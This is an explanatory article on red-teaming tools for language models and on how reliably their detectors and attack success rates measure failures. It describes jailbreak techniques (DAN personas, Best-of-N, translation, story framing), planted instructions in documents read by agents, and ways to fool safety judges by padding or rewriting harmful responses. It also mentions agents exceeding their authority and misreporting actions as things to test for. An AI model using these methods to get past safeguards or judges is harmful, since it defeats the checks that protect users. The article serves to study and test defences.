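garak supplied almost three quarters of the 5,475 prompts. Almost three quarters of its own prompts were in the context and continuation category, which covers attempts to draw out biased or otherwise undesirable text. Its large total is therefore a poor guide to its breadth. A count of prompts also undervalues PyRIT, because each of its 20 multi-turn tests is a whole conversation.

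The categories are also broad. "Code generation" includes both requests for malware and ordinary requests that may lead to insecure code. In this category, garak's attacks succeeded between 46% and 82% of the time, depending on the model, and CyberSecEval's between 10% and 20%, but the tests are so different that these rates are hardly comparable.

Brokman and colleagues concluded that the tools with mostly fixed prompts had the more effective attacks. This is weaker evidence for fixed prompts than it seems, because each tool had its own goals and measure of success, and the detectors made many mistakes. The results within PyRIT are mixed. Its conversations succeeded against GPT-4o 45% of the time, compared with 9% for its single-turn jailbreaks. Against Mistral Small, the conversations succeeded 19% to 30% of the time, less often than the jailbreaks. Twenty conversations are too few to show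 which approach works better.

All of this describes software from the second half of 2024, when PyRIT was at version 0.2.2. Rubinlake's *PyRIT* records version 1.0.0 in July 2026, which added techniques taken from garak, and version 1.1.0 in September. Brokman and colleagues found that users couldn't customise garak's attacks, but GOAT now accepts the tester's own goals. The numbers show how uneven coverage can be, but a developer shouldn't use them to choose a tool today.

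### Tests for agents

None of the five categories covers agents that use tools, and an attacker may never interact with an agent directly. A test of indirect prompt injection needs an ordinary task, a document with a planted instruction, and a forbidden action to watch for. For example, a tester might ask a bank's assistant to summarise a letter containing an instruction to forward the customer's account details. Running the same task with a clean letter shows whether the assistant can still do its job. Rampart, a tool that Microsoft built on PyRIT and released in May 2026, focuses on these attacks. CyberScoop reported that Rampart adds hostile and harmless scenarios to the development process so that developers can test an agent continuously while they build it.

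garak's Agent Breaker goes after an agent's tools. It reads a list of them from a file or, if there is none, asks the agent. An attacking model looks for weaknesses in each tool and writes an attack. If the attack fails, the model studies the earlier attempts and tries again in a new conversation, up to five times per tool by default. garak checks for success by talking to the agent, which is a real limitation. An agent may claim to have deleted a file when it hasn't, or leave a tool off its list. A tester who can see the tools' own logs has much better evidence. Agent Breaker is not part of the default scan either.

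Giskard's *Excessive Agency (OWASP LLM 06)* lists probes for actions that go beyond an agent's authority. A bank's agent, for example, might issue a refund that only staff may approve, or show one customer another customer's account. Long-running agents are harder to test because an instruction planted in an agent's memory may have no effect for days. The Cloud Security Alliance found PyRIT limited in tracking an agent's state and analysing its behaviour over long periods.

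### Agents that assemble the tests

Choosing among so many methods now takes considerable work. The security company Dreadnode has built an agent to do it, which Dheekonda, who previously worked on PyRIT, and colleagues describe in a paper. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks from more than 45 attacks, 450 alterations and 130 scoring methods, runs the tests and writes up the results. Pairing each attack with one alteration at a time gives over 20,000 combinations for every goal, far more than anyone would try by hand.

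Dheekonda and colleagues report that the agent attacked Llama Scout, a Meta model from 2025, with a success rate of about 85% and no human-written code. They also claim that it cuts weeks of work to hours. This is a company's account of its own product, and the case study covers a single model. The saving is plausible, since much of the work the agent replaces is configuration. But a high success rate against one model doesn't show whether the agent chooses its attacks as well as an expert would.

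Giskard's Hub added similar agents in version 3.1.0, dated November 2026. They explore the application, build a model of its risks and run attacks that target those risks. The user can choose a light audit or a full one, which tests every risk scenario in several waves. With either kind of agent, the tester should check which attacks it ran. If it never tried translation, the absence of translation failures in the report is not evidence that the application resists such attacks.

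### Fixed or generated tests

Fixed suites let developers compare results between runs. If a developer runs the same prompts before and after an update and gets many more failures, the update is a likely cause, once random variation is ruled out. If each run uses newly generated prompts, the difference may come from the prompts.

Anyone can download garak's prompts, including the developers of the models it tests. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that models can become over-optimised for fixed benchmarks, which give a false sense of security. This can happen without cheating, because well-known jailbreaks circulate widely, and a developer who trains a model to refuse them will improve its score even if a slightly different jailbreak still works. An attacker who adapts to the target will generally succeed more often than a fixed suite of prompts does.

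Generated tests are harder to train against, but their quality is limited by the model that writes them, and they cost more. Developers can also save them and reuse them as fixed tests. Red Hat's pipeline can reuse a saved set of prompts, and Giskard's new audits produce a dataset of attacks for later evaluations. Rerunning saved attacks is a good way to check that a repair has worked. It is less useful for comparing an old version of an application with a new one, because the attacks were fitted to the old version's weaknesses, and the new version may pass them but have different weaknesses. A developer who can afford both should rerun the saved prompts after every change and generate new attacks before each major release.

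## Deciding whether a response is a failure

As garak's *Understanding detectors* explains, a scan produces too many responses for people to check, so any mistakes the detector makes directly affect the reported failure rate. Detectors use string matching, trained classifiers, or judge models.

### What each type of detector does

String-matching detectors, which garak used in the DAN run against GPT-2, look for fixed words or patterns and return yes or no. Some look instead for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if they find none. These rules take little compute, always give the same result for the same text, and are open for anyone to read. But they ignore context, so they miss failures that contain none of the listed strings and can misclassify a response that contains one. They also go out of date as models change how they phrase refusals.

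A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to recognise one kind of text, such as toxic language. It usually takes only the response as input and returns a score between 0 and 1, which the tool compares with a threshold. It can recognise wording that nobody listed in advance, but it becomes unreliable on text unlike its training examples, and it does not explain its score.

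The tool gives a judge model the response, usually the prompt, and a description of what counts as a failure. According to Brokman and colleagues, PyRIT's judges can return yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 1, along with a written explanation. A judge model can often distinguish a refusal that mentions a crime from instructions for committing it. But it can also misapply its instructions, or judge a response by its style instead of its content. It also costs more, because every response needs another call to a language model.

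Judge models and classifiers overlap, because developers often fine-tune a language model (train it further) solely for judging. StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes both as a marking scheme for a general-purpose model and as a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned version grades the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 1. A graded score can separate a vague answer from full instructions, but much of that detail is lost when a tester converts the scores into a success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge models, counted every response above 0.5 as harmful and the rest as harmless, so scores of 0.51 and 0.99 counted the same.

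Researchers have used many different judges to measure success rates. The free package JudgeZoo collects 13 of them. According to *AdversariaLLM* (2025), four are prompts for a general-purpose model, eight are fine-tuned models (counting two versions of one of them), and one filters out false positives. The package warns users if their setup departs from the original, for example by using a different model. This makes it much easier to repeat someone else's scoring, but another team that runs the same judge will also repeat its mistakes.

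### How often detectors get it wrong

Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 responses by hand to find out how often the four scanners' detectors were right. For each scanner and type of attack, they then calculated a margin of error for the reported success rate.

| Tool | Smallest margin of error | Largest margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| garak | under 1% | 26.4% |
| PyRIT | under 1% | 22.7% |
| CyberSecEval | 10.7% | 19.8% |
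| Giskard | under 1% | 15.6% |

Brokman and colleagues equate garak's largest margin with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks, but they don't show how they derived one figure from the other. The smallest margins for garak were in a category whose labelled responses came from a probe for known malicious signatures. A failure in that category is a fixed string, which is what string matching handles best.

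PyRIT and Giskard, which rely mainly on judge models, were the most reliable on average. But PyRIT reported a success rate of only 9% in its conversations with Llama 3 8B, where its margin was 22.7%, so the reported rate is nearly meaningless. The margin is also based on very little data, since the researchers labelled only 45 conversations across all four target models. They left out every response with an ambiguous outcome, so the detectors probably do worse in a real scan.

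Three of the misjudged responses show how the errors arise.

- A jailbreak told the model to play DAN, and the model replied that it was willing to produce unethical content. Giskard's string detector passed the response, because its rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal.
- In a garak test, the model adopted a persona called ANTI-DAN and opened with "ANTI-DAN here!" The detector was looking for "ANTI-DAN:", with a colon, and missed it.
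- A PyRIT conversation asked for two answers to each question, one standard and one unrestricted. The standard answer was a refusal, and the unrestricted one explained how to hide one's tracks online. The judge model's explanation acknowledged this information but passed the response anyway, on the grounds that it contained a refusal.

The ANTI-DAN case is less clear than the other two. The model then promised help "with the utmost caution and safety in mind", so a developer worried about harmful content might accept the response. Brokman and colleagues counted it as a successful attack because the model had adopted the persona, which the detector was also meant to look for. garak describes a match only as a "possible jailbreak".

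A newer study from the same company, Fujitsu, suggests that the problem has outlasted the 2024 versions. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested garak 0.13.2, in which 82% of the built-in detectors still follow fixed rules. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models and scored each one twice, once with garak's default detector and once with a judge model, Grok 4.1. They then calculated the disagreement rate:

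D = (number of responses with different verdicts) / (number of responses)

The two detectors disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than 50% in six. Swapping one detector for the other can't change the reported success rate by more than the share of responses on which they disagree, and it often changes the rate by less because opposite disagreements cancel. Even so, Erez and colleagues found that the choice of detector could move a rate by up to 33% in either direction.

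Disagreement alone doesn't show which detector is wrong. In a category called "Misleading", Grok and garak's detectors disagreed on 97% of responses, probably because they applied different definitions of success rather than because they made random errors. Two detectors that each decided by a fair coin toss would disagree only half the time. Grok used one general set of criteria for all 25 categories, while garak's detectors are paired with particular probes.

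To decide between the two verdicts, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge the same responses without seeing either. Replacing garak's detectors where disagreement was high raised accuracy, measured as agreement with GPT-5.2, from 72% to 89%. People checked some of GPT-5.2's labels and found them reliable. But two language models may well make some of the same mistakes, which could account for part of the improvement.

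### Correcting the reported rate

If a tester knows how often a detector errs, simple arithmetic can correct the reported rate. Let p be the true rate, the share of responses that really are failures. The detector flags a share s of the real failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share f of the acceptable responses (its false-positive rate). Out of N responses, pN are failures, and the detector flags spN of them. The other (1 − p)N are acceptable, and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the observed rate q:

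q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the true rate gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Take an invented detector with a sensitivity of 63% and a false-positive rate of 5%. (The 63% is what garak's worst result would imply if the 37% error rate means missed attacks.)

| True rate | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Observed rate | Share of flagged responses that are real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
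| 1% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 11% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 4.5% | 10.8% | 58% |
| 50% | 31.5% | 2.5% | 34.0% | 93% |

At a true failure rate of 10%, the observed rate is almost right, but only because the false alarms happen to offset the missed failures. At a true rate of 50%, the reported rate is much too low, and at 1% it is more than five times too high. If a developer fixes nine out of ten failures, bringing the true rate from 10% to 1%, the scanner's reported rate will fall by only about half, and eight out of nine of the responses it then flags will be acceptable.

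The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and f. If the false-positive rate is 5%, an observed rate of 5.6% corresponds to a true rate of 1%. If the false-positive rate is 4%, the true rate is 2.7%, and if it is 6%, the formula gives a negative number. Estimating a 5% false-positive rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 responses that people have labelled acceptable. Most scans of a robust target therefore can't distinguish a very low failure rate from zero.

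garak publishes figures that can go into this formula. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how its developers test detectors on labelled responses and rank them by F1, a score that combines two measures:

precision = real failures flagged / all responses flagged

recall = real failures flagged / all real failures

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is another name for sensitivity. Garak rates an F1 above 0.8 as "excellent" and an F1 of 0.2 or less as "critical". It also gives a confidence interval if there are at least 50 labelled responses. A program calculates the interval by drawing 10,000 random samples from the labelled responses, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much F1 varies among them.

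These labels can mislead because F1 depends on how common failures are in the test set. If half the labelled responses are failures, the invented detector scores 0.75, which garak labels "good". If 1% are failures, the same detector scores 0.19 and is labelled "critical". The recall for acceptable responses, also in the file, is more useful. It is the share of acceptable responses that the detector correctly passes, and subtracting it from 1 gives the false-positive rate, which a tester can use with the sensitivity to correct a result.

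Some detectors have no scores, and language models produced some of the labels. The documentation also warns that a low F1 for a string detector may only mean that the detector covers a narrow set of cases. That is a reasonable explanation, but the scan still misses failures outside those cases.

### Judge models under pressure

Judge models do better than fixed rules in Brokman and colleagues' tests, but their error rates change with the text they are judging. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. They had another model rewrite each response as a list, a news report or a story, and a person confirmed that almost none of the rewrites changed whether a response was harmful. They also tried to fool the judges by adding text to the original responses, either harmless material before or after the harmful part,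 or an instruction to rate the response as safe.

| Judge | Harmless responses wrongly flagged | Harmful responses missed | Missed when rewritten as a story | Missed under the most effective added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 22% | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses, but adding a long harmless passage made it miss every harmful one. HarmBench was the most robust in the main test but missed 94% of harmful responses when the passage was long enough. The plain instruction to rate the response as safe hardly affected these four judges, though it worked on a general-purpose judge model that Eiras and colleagues also tried.

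This matters even when nobody is attacking the judge. The PyRIT conversation that asked for two answers produced much the same pattern, a refusal followed by harmful advice, and its judge failed too. A story-writing jailbreak may also produce a response in the style that judges misread. The error rates a tester measures on plain responses may therefore be wrong for the attacks that matter most.

Even the error rates on the original responses distort a scan. If 10% of attacks succeed, WildGuard will report 20.6% and ShieldGemma 14%. ShieldGemma's figure is closer because the harmful responses it misses offset some of its false alarms. If half of the attacks succeed, ShieldGemma will report only 30%. These figures are rough. WildGuard's 12% false-positive rate, for example, is based on six errors in 50 harmless responses, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 24%.

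*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a larger study with more pessimistic results, ran five kinds of attack against four open models and collected 6,642 human labels on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), counting 3 or more as harmful. It then tested HarmBench, Llama Guard 3 and two other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The judges were right only a little more than half the time, and changing the threshold didn't help much. On a common measure of how well scores separate two groups, where 0.5 is pure guessing and 1 is perfect separation, one judge's results on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

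But the title exaggerates the problem for an ordinary scan. To save labour, the researchers labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any judge would classify correctly, and the harmless responses that remained were ones StrongREJECT had misclassified. Eiras and colleagues found 92% accuracy for Llama Guard 3 on a more ordinary mixture, so the two results are compatible. The low accuracy is a good warning about borderline responses, but it can't be used in the correction formula for a whole scan.

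The finding about repeated attacks applies more widely. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a prompt and succeeds if the judge flags any of the responses. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless responses is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which comes to 63% for 1,000 responses and more than 99.9% for 10,000. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks. When the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, it had the lowest. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed, so it can underestimate the true rate.

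Both studies tested open judges built for moderation or safety testing. Newer general-purpose models may do better, but no one has yet tested them on difficult responses with human labels.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is for people to label a sample of the responses from the scan itself. They should label some of the responses that the detector passed as well as some that it flagged. The true rate is then:

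p = q × (share of flagged responses that are failures) + (1 − q) × (share of passed responses that are failures)

This avoids relying on error rates from another set of responses, but it works poorly when failures are rare. With the hypothetical detector and a true failure rate of 1%, only about four in 1,000 passed responses are missed failures, so a tester who labels 200 passed responses will probably find one or none.

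People also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from an "oracle", the ideal verdict that the judge approximates. When the standard is a company's policy, the oracle is what an expert would decide after applying that policy to the response. A precise standard can still have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus", a standard on which every labeller would agree.

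Real standards differ in less obvious ways. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to count malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run, because they were judging whether the model had complied. A security team that wanted to know whether the model could help a criminal might reasonably pass the same response. The researchers checked 90 assignments completed by outside labellers and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. This is good evidence that the labellers followed the rule, but not that the rule suits other purposes. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets, and they argue that such choices define what counts as harmful. Developers therefore have a reason to write down their definition before labelling anything.

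A judge's errors are easier to find when it explains its verdicts in writing. The explanation from PyRIT's judge showed at once that it had treated any refusal as enough for a pass. CyberSecEval gave no reason when it passed a response containing code to help criminals hide their servers, so Brokman and colleagues couldn't tell what had gone wrong. But an explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not describe what produced the verdict. It also helps only if someone reads it, which is impractical for thousands of responses.

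Using several judges sounds like an obvious improvement, and it would be if their mistakes were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured agreement with a score based on p, here the share of judges that call a response harmful:

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The agreement score equals 1 when all the judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. For some harmful requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong. One judge that was right 54% of the time overall was right only 17% of the time on responses that the other three all misjudged. If the judges' errors had been independent, that figure would have stayed near 54%. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. Testers can still use disagreement to choose which responses people should read, as long as they also sample from the cases where the judges agree.

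Erez and colleagues limit costs by checking where garak's cheap rules and a judge model disagree. A tester keeps the rules where the judge model nearly always agrees with them, as it did for a category called "Continuation", and pays for the judge model only where replacing the rules seems to improve accuracy. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, though it will leave errors in place wherever the rules and the judge model make the same ones.

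Brokman and colleagues want regulators to set a minimum accuracy for detectors. A tool whose detector fell below the minimum for some class of vulnerabilities wouldn't qualify to test for that class, however many attacks the tool had. This would stop a vendor from claiming coverage merely because its tool sends the right prompts. But accuracy is the wrong measure, because if 1% of responses are failures, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. A better rule would set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false-positive rate for each class of attack, and require new tests as models' responses change. Someone would have to pay for the labelling each time, and if the labelled responses were public, developers could soon tune their detectors to pass.

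## Why two success rates may not be comparable

Even with a perfect detector, two attack success rates (ASRs) may measure different things. Some testers calculate the share of responses that are failures. Others calculate the share of goals that an attack achieves, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, and count a goal as achieved if any one of several responses complies. garak now reports both. In an example from garak's *Reporting*, the target gives five responses to each of five prompts, and one response to each prompt is a failure. The rate is 20% per response and 100% per prompt.

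An ASR also depends on the goals, sampling settings, system prompt, detector and testing code. A difference in any of these can make one model look safer than another when it isn't.

### One attempt or a hundred

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

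1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 87%. Two testers could therefore correctly report 2% and 87% for the same target, one counting success per attempt and the other counting success within 100 attempts.

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
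| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% |

The number of attempts per prompt can change without the tester noticing if a tool's default changes. In 2024, garak collected ten responses per prompt by default, but the default is now five.

The formula holds for a single prompt, with independent attempts that all have the same chance of success. It doesn't hold for attacks that adapt after each refusal, and a tester can't apply it to an average over prompts. Suppose 2% of all attempts across 100 prompts succeed. If every prompt has a 2% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once on about 87 prompts. But if two prompts always work and the other 98 never do, the number stays at two however many attempts the tester makes. When applied to an average, the formula gives the highest possible success rate, and any variation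 between prompts makes the actual rate lower.

Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, can affect the success rate for a single attempt differently from the success rate for repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 models 49 times on each of 100 harmful prompts, under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature. A higher temperature made success less likely on many prompts, but on others it raised the chance from almost zero to slightly above zero. Over 49 attempts these small chances add up, so a persistent attacker would succeed on more prompts.

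The same researchers found a published comparison that mixed up the two kinds of rate. A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of goals against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG, a search that uses the target's weights to find a suffix. But GCG got one response per goal, using the suffix from its last step, while Generation Exploitation got 392 (eight under each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising. If each response had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 would be 98%. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

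Changing the number of attempts allowed per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of science fiction, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. They ran both on 50 harmful requests to Vicuna, a small open model. When DeepInception got one response per request and the rewriting attack got up to 25, the rewriting attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When both got up to five, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the reversal.

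An attack that gets many attempts should at least succeed more often than the plain request repeated as many times, and that baseline can be high. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 once each, without a jailbreak, no detector flagged a response. When they sent each request 100 times, a judge model flagged at least one response as harmful for half of the requests. If all the requests were equally likely to work, a 0.7% chance of a harmful response on each attempt would produce this result. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless responses would also produce it, if it scored all 100 responses to each request. An informal check by hand found harmful responses to 42% of the requests, which suggests that most of the successes were real.

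Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a very high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from the number of attempts.

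### When a comparison is valid

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing two attack success rates means comparing the quantities they estimate. A tester who reports that 65% of attacks succeeded on 50 prompts usually wants to draw a conclusion about other prompts of the same kind. The quantity being estimated, or estimand, is then the chance of success across all such prompts. To define it, the tester has to specify what counts as a success, what range of goals the prompts represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources.

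According to this argument, a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence: comparing the two estimands would be good evidence for the claim in question. The second is measurement validity: each ASR accurately measures its estimand.

The comparison between GCG and Generation Exploitation is not coherent because their success rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to judging a new medical treatment by how many patients survive two years and the old treatment by how many survive three. A larger sample would make both rates more precise without making them comparable.

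Comparisons between types of harm often have the same problem. If a model fails on 40% of prompts about hate speech and 20% of prompts about fraud, the hate speech prompts may have been more effective at getting past its safeguards. The comparison would make sense if each set were a fair sample of what real users send, since the rates would then show which kind of failure is more common in use.

The choice of goals can also make a measurement invalid. The study of 17 jailbreaks included ten prompts about political activities and reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI banned such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts against the policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying with one prompt would clearly break the policy, that complying with two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. Many of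 the prompts also ask whether the model *can* produce campaign material, so a model can answer yes without producing any.

Detector errors can also make two models with the same failure rate appear to differ. In one of the paper's examples, two models both fail half the time and the detector is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60% because the detector misses more failures on the first model and raises more false alarms on the second. The choice of detector can change how attacks rank, too. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and found that this attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time according to a judge model. It ranked first of eight attacks under the phrase search and last under the judge model. When they read the 50 selected responses from Vicuna,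 they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Testers can easily overlook the system prompt because the tool may supply one. If neither the tester nor the probe sets a system prompt, garak sends "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt" to targets that accept one. A bank's chatbot has quite different instructions. *AdversariaLLM* points out that a model trained to resist attacks under one system prompt may look less robust under another.

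Two success rates may not be comparable even when the tester used the same procedure on both targets, for example if the developer has trained one of them on the test prompts. Success rates from different procedures can sometimes be compared. To compare toxic output in English and French, a tester needs different prompts and perhaps different detectors, but a single definition of toxicity.

These conditions are strict, and most comparisons between attack success rates from different papers or tools probably fail them. A developer who tests two versions of one application with the same prompts, attempts, settings and detector can compare the success rates much more reliably, but still has to check that the detector is equally reliable on both versions. The argument doesn't apply to red teaming that only looks for weaknesses.

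### Errors in the testing code

Two teams can agree on all of this and still get different ASRs because of bugs. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for running attacks on open models, fixes several such bugs.

One bug affects attacks that search for a suffix. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the search swaps tokens directly. But a real attacker usually has to send ordinary text, which the model's software splits into tokens. If the request ends in "test" and the suffix starts with "ing", the software might merge them into the single token "testing". The search would then have found a sequence of tokens that no text can produce. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation for this problem, while earlier tools checked only the suffix and so missed merges at its edges.

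The stricter check affected 94% of 3,000 GCG runs, most of them only slightly. The share of candidates that the tool discarded rose from 54.7% to 56.4%, or about four more in a typical run of 250. In some cases, though, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older checks could not be sent.

Other bugs were in the chat templates, the fixed text that software puts around each message to show whether the user or the model is speaking. Some templates on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, differed from the model developers' own. Some models also had the wrong marker for the end of a turn. With such bugs, a model may receive input in a form it didn't see in training, which may change its response to an attack.

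With the corrections, ASRs were up to 28% higher on some models, using the same weights, prompts and attack. The older code had therefore made these models look more robust than they were. The paper doesn't specify whether the 28% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the old rate were 50%, a relative increase would raise it to 64%, and a percentage-point increase would raise it to 78%.

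A third problem is that a model's output can depend on whether a prompt is run alone or in a batch. Testers batch prompts to save time, and software usually pads the shorter ones to the length of the longest. If the model always picks the most probable next token, its output should be the same either way, apart from small rounding effects. The researchers found much larger differences in batches with prompts of different lengths, although they don't identify the exact fault. They wrote their own code for such batches and report that, with it, Llama 3.1 8B's 256-token outputs matched the single-prompt reference 71% of the time, compared with 19% for the standard code.

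Those percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where outputs from the new code matched the reference for only the first 53 tokens on average. If 71% of the outputs had matched for all 256 tokens, the average would be at least 182. The two figures may come from different tests. Both show an improvement for this model, but the new code did slightly worse than the old for one of the six models in the appendix.

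Some templates insert the current date, so a tester who repeats a run a month later unknowingly sends the model a different input. Results can also vary between types of hardware.

### What a confidence interval covers

An ASR also varies by chance. If a tester observes a failure rate q in n independent responses, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n)

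If a model fails 20 times in 100 responses, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 12% to 28%, and the interval for its pass rate runs from about 72% to 88%. If a second model fails 30 times in 100, the difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the models may be equally robust. With 400 responses from each model and the same failure rates, the interval would run from about 4 to 16 points, which is good evidence of a real difference.

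By default, garak calculates its confidence intervals with the bootstrap, the random resampling method it also uses for its detectors' F1 scores. The bootstrap needs at least 30 results. The intervals account for a detector's error rates if garak has measured them. Otherwise, garak treats the detector as perfect.

The basic bootstrap doesn't work when a scan finds no failures. If all 100 responses pass, every random sample drawn from them contains only passes, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. But a target with a true failure rate of 3% would produce no failures in 100 independent responses about 5% of the time.

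Repeated responses to the same prompt are another difficulty, because they aren't independent evidence about the target's behaviour on other prompts. Suppose a scan sends 50 prompts five times each and finds a failure rate of 20%. If a tester treats the 250 responses as independent, the margin of error is 5 percentage points. But if each prompt gives the same result all five times, there are only 50 independent observations, and the margin is 11 points. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole prompts instead of single responses. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), from the job-search company Indeed, used simulations to test bootstrap methods on data with several runs per input. Some methods went wrong because they estimated something other than the accuracy of a single run.

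A confidence interval does not account for attacks that the tester left out. A scan with thousands of old jailbreaks can therefore produce a very narrow interval around a success rate that poorly predicts how often next month's attacks will succeed.

### What a run has to record

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they publish. The researchers had to run new experiments because existing logs weren't detailed enough. A complete log lets another tester recalculate a per-response rate as a per-prompt rate, or apply a different detector to the saved responses.

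The logs of Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), show what such a record can contain. The table draws on UK AISI's *Log Files* and two companion pages, *inspect_ai.log* and an older guide to the *Log Viewer*.

| What to record | What it is for | What Inspect keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Model, task, dataset and code version | Running the same test again | All four, with the code version as a git revision |
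| Sampling settings | Finding differences in temperature and similar settings | The settings at the start and any changes during the run |
| Every input, response and score | Recalculating the ASR or applying a new detector | All of them, for each test case |
| Corrections to scores | Checking who changed a verdict and why | The original score and each edit, with its author and reason |
| Exact requests to the model's provider | Finding text or settings that the software added | The first few for each model and any that caused errors, unless the tester asks for all |

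Inspect also saves the IDs of requests to several major providers, including retries, so a developer can ask the provider about a particular response. Testers can mark individual cases as invalid and give a reason, which is better than deleting them. By default, Inspect doesn't keep every exact request. This saves storage but could miss a change partway through a long run, so it makes sense to keep them all when a result matters.

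For attacks, Nguyen and colleagues recommend also reporting the maximum number of responses per goal, the rule for stopping early, and any other models the attack uses. They suggest plotting success against the number of attempts, which would show both the 2% and the 87%. *AdversariaLLM* separates the computation spent on finding an attack from that spent on collecting responses. It also stores every token the model receives, which would reveal any date the template inserted.

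The record of a run has to include the software version. garak's *analyze* warns that its analysis tools are meant for reports from the same version of garak and may not work with reports from older versions. Setting a random seed, which garak leaves blank by default, can make some random choices repeatable. But if a provider changes or withdraws a commercial model, nobody can repeat the run, and the saved responses are the only evidence left.

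## Turning thousands of results into one score

A garak scan produces a separate pass rate for every pair of probe and detector, and a reader has to know what each probe does to tell whether the results are good. In January 2026, garak's developers added a way to reduce a scan to one number from 1.0 to 5.0, where higher is better. They call it TBSA but expand the abbreviation inconsistently. The garak document *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* names the method in its title but calls the result a "Tier-Biased Score Aggregate" in its text. The proposal that introduced the score used "security" instead of "score". "Tier-biased score aggregate" is the best reading because the documentation defines the number that way and the calculation favours some tiers of probes over others.

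### From pass rates to grades

The calculation starts from the pass rate. In an example from garak's *Reading the results*, a detector for offensive words accepts 17 of 20 responses, so the pass rate is 85%.

It is hard to say whether 85% is good. It might be excellent against a powerful jailbreak and dreadful on a test that every other model passes. garak's FAQ warns that scores from different probes have no common scale and that nobody can meaningfully compare them. (It also answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity.) TBSA tries to get around this by comparing the target with other models on each test separately. If x is the target's pass rate, and the reference models have a mean pass rate μ with a standard deviation σ, the target's Z-score is

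Z = (x − μ) / σ

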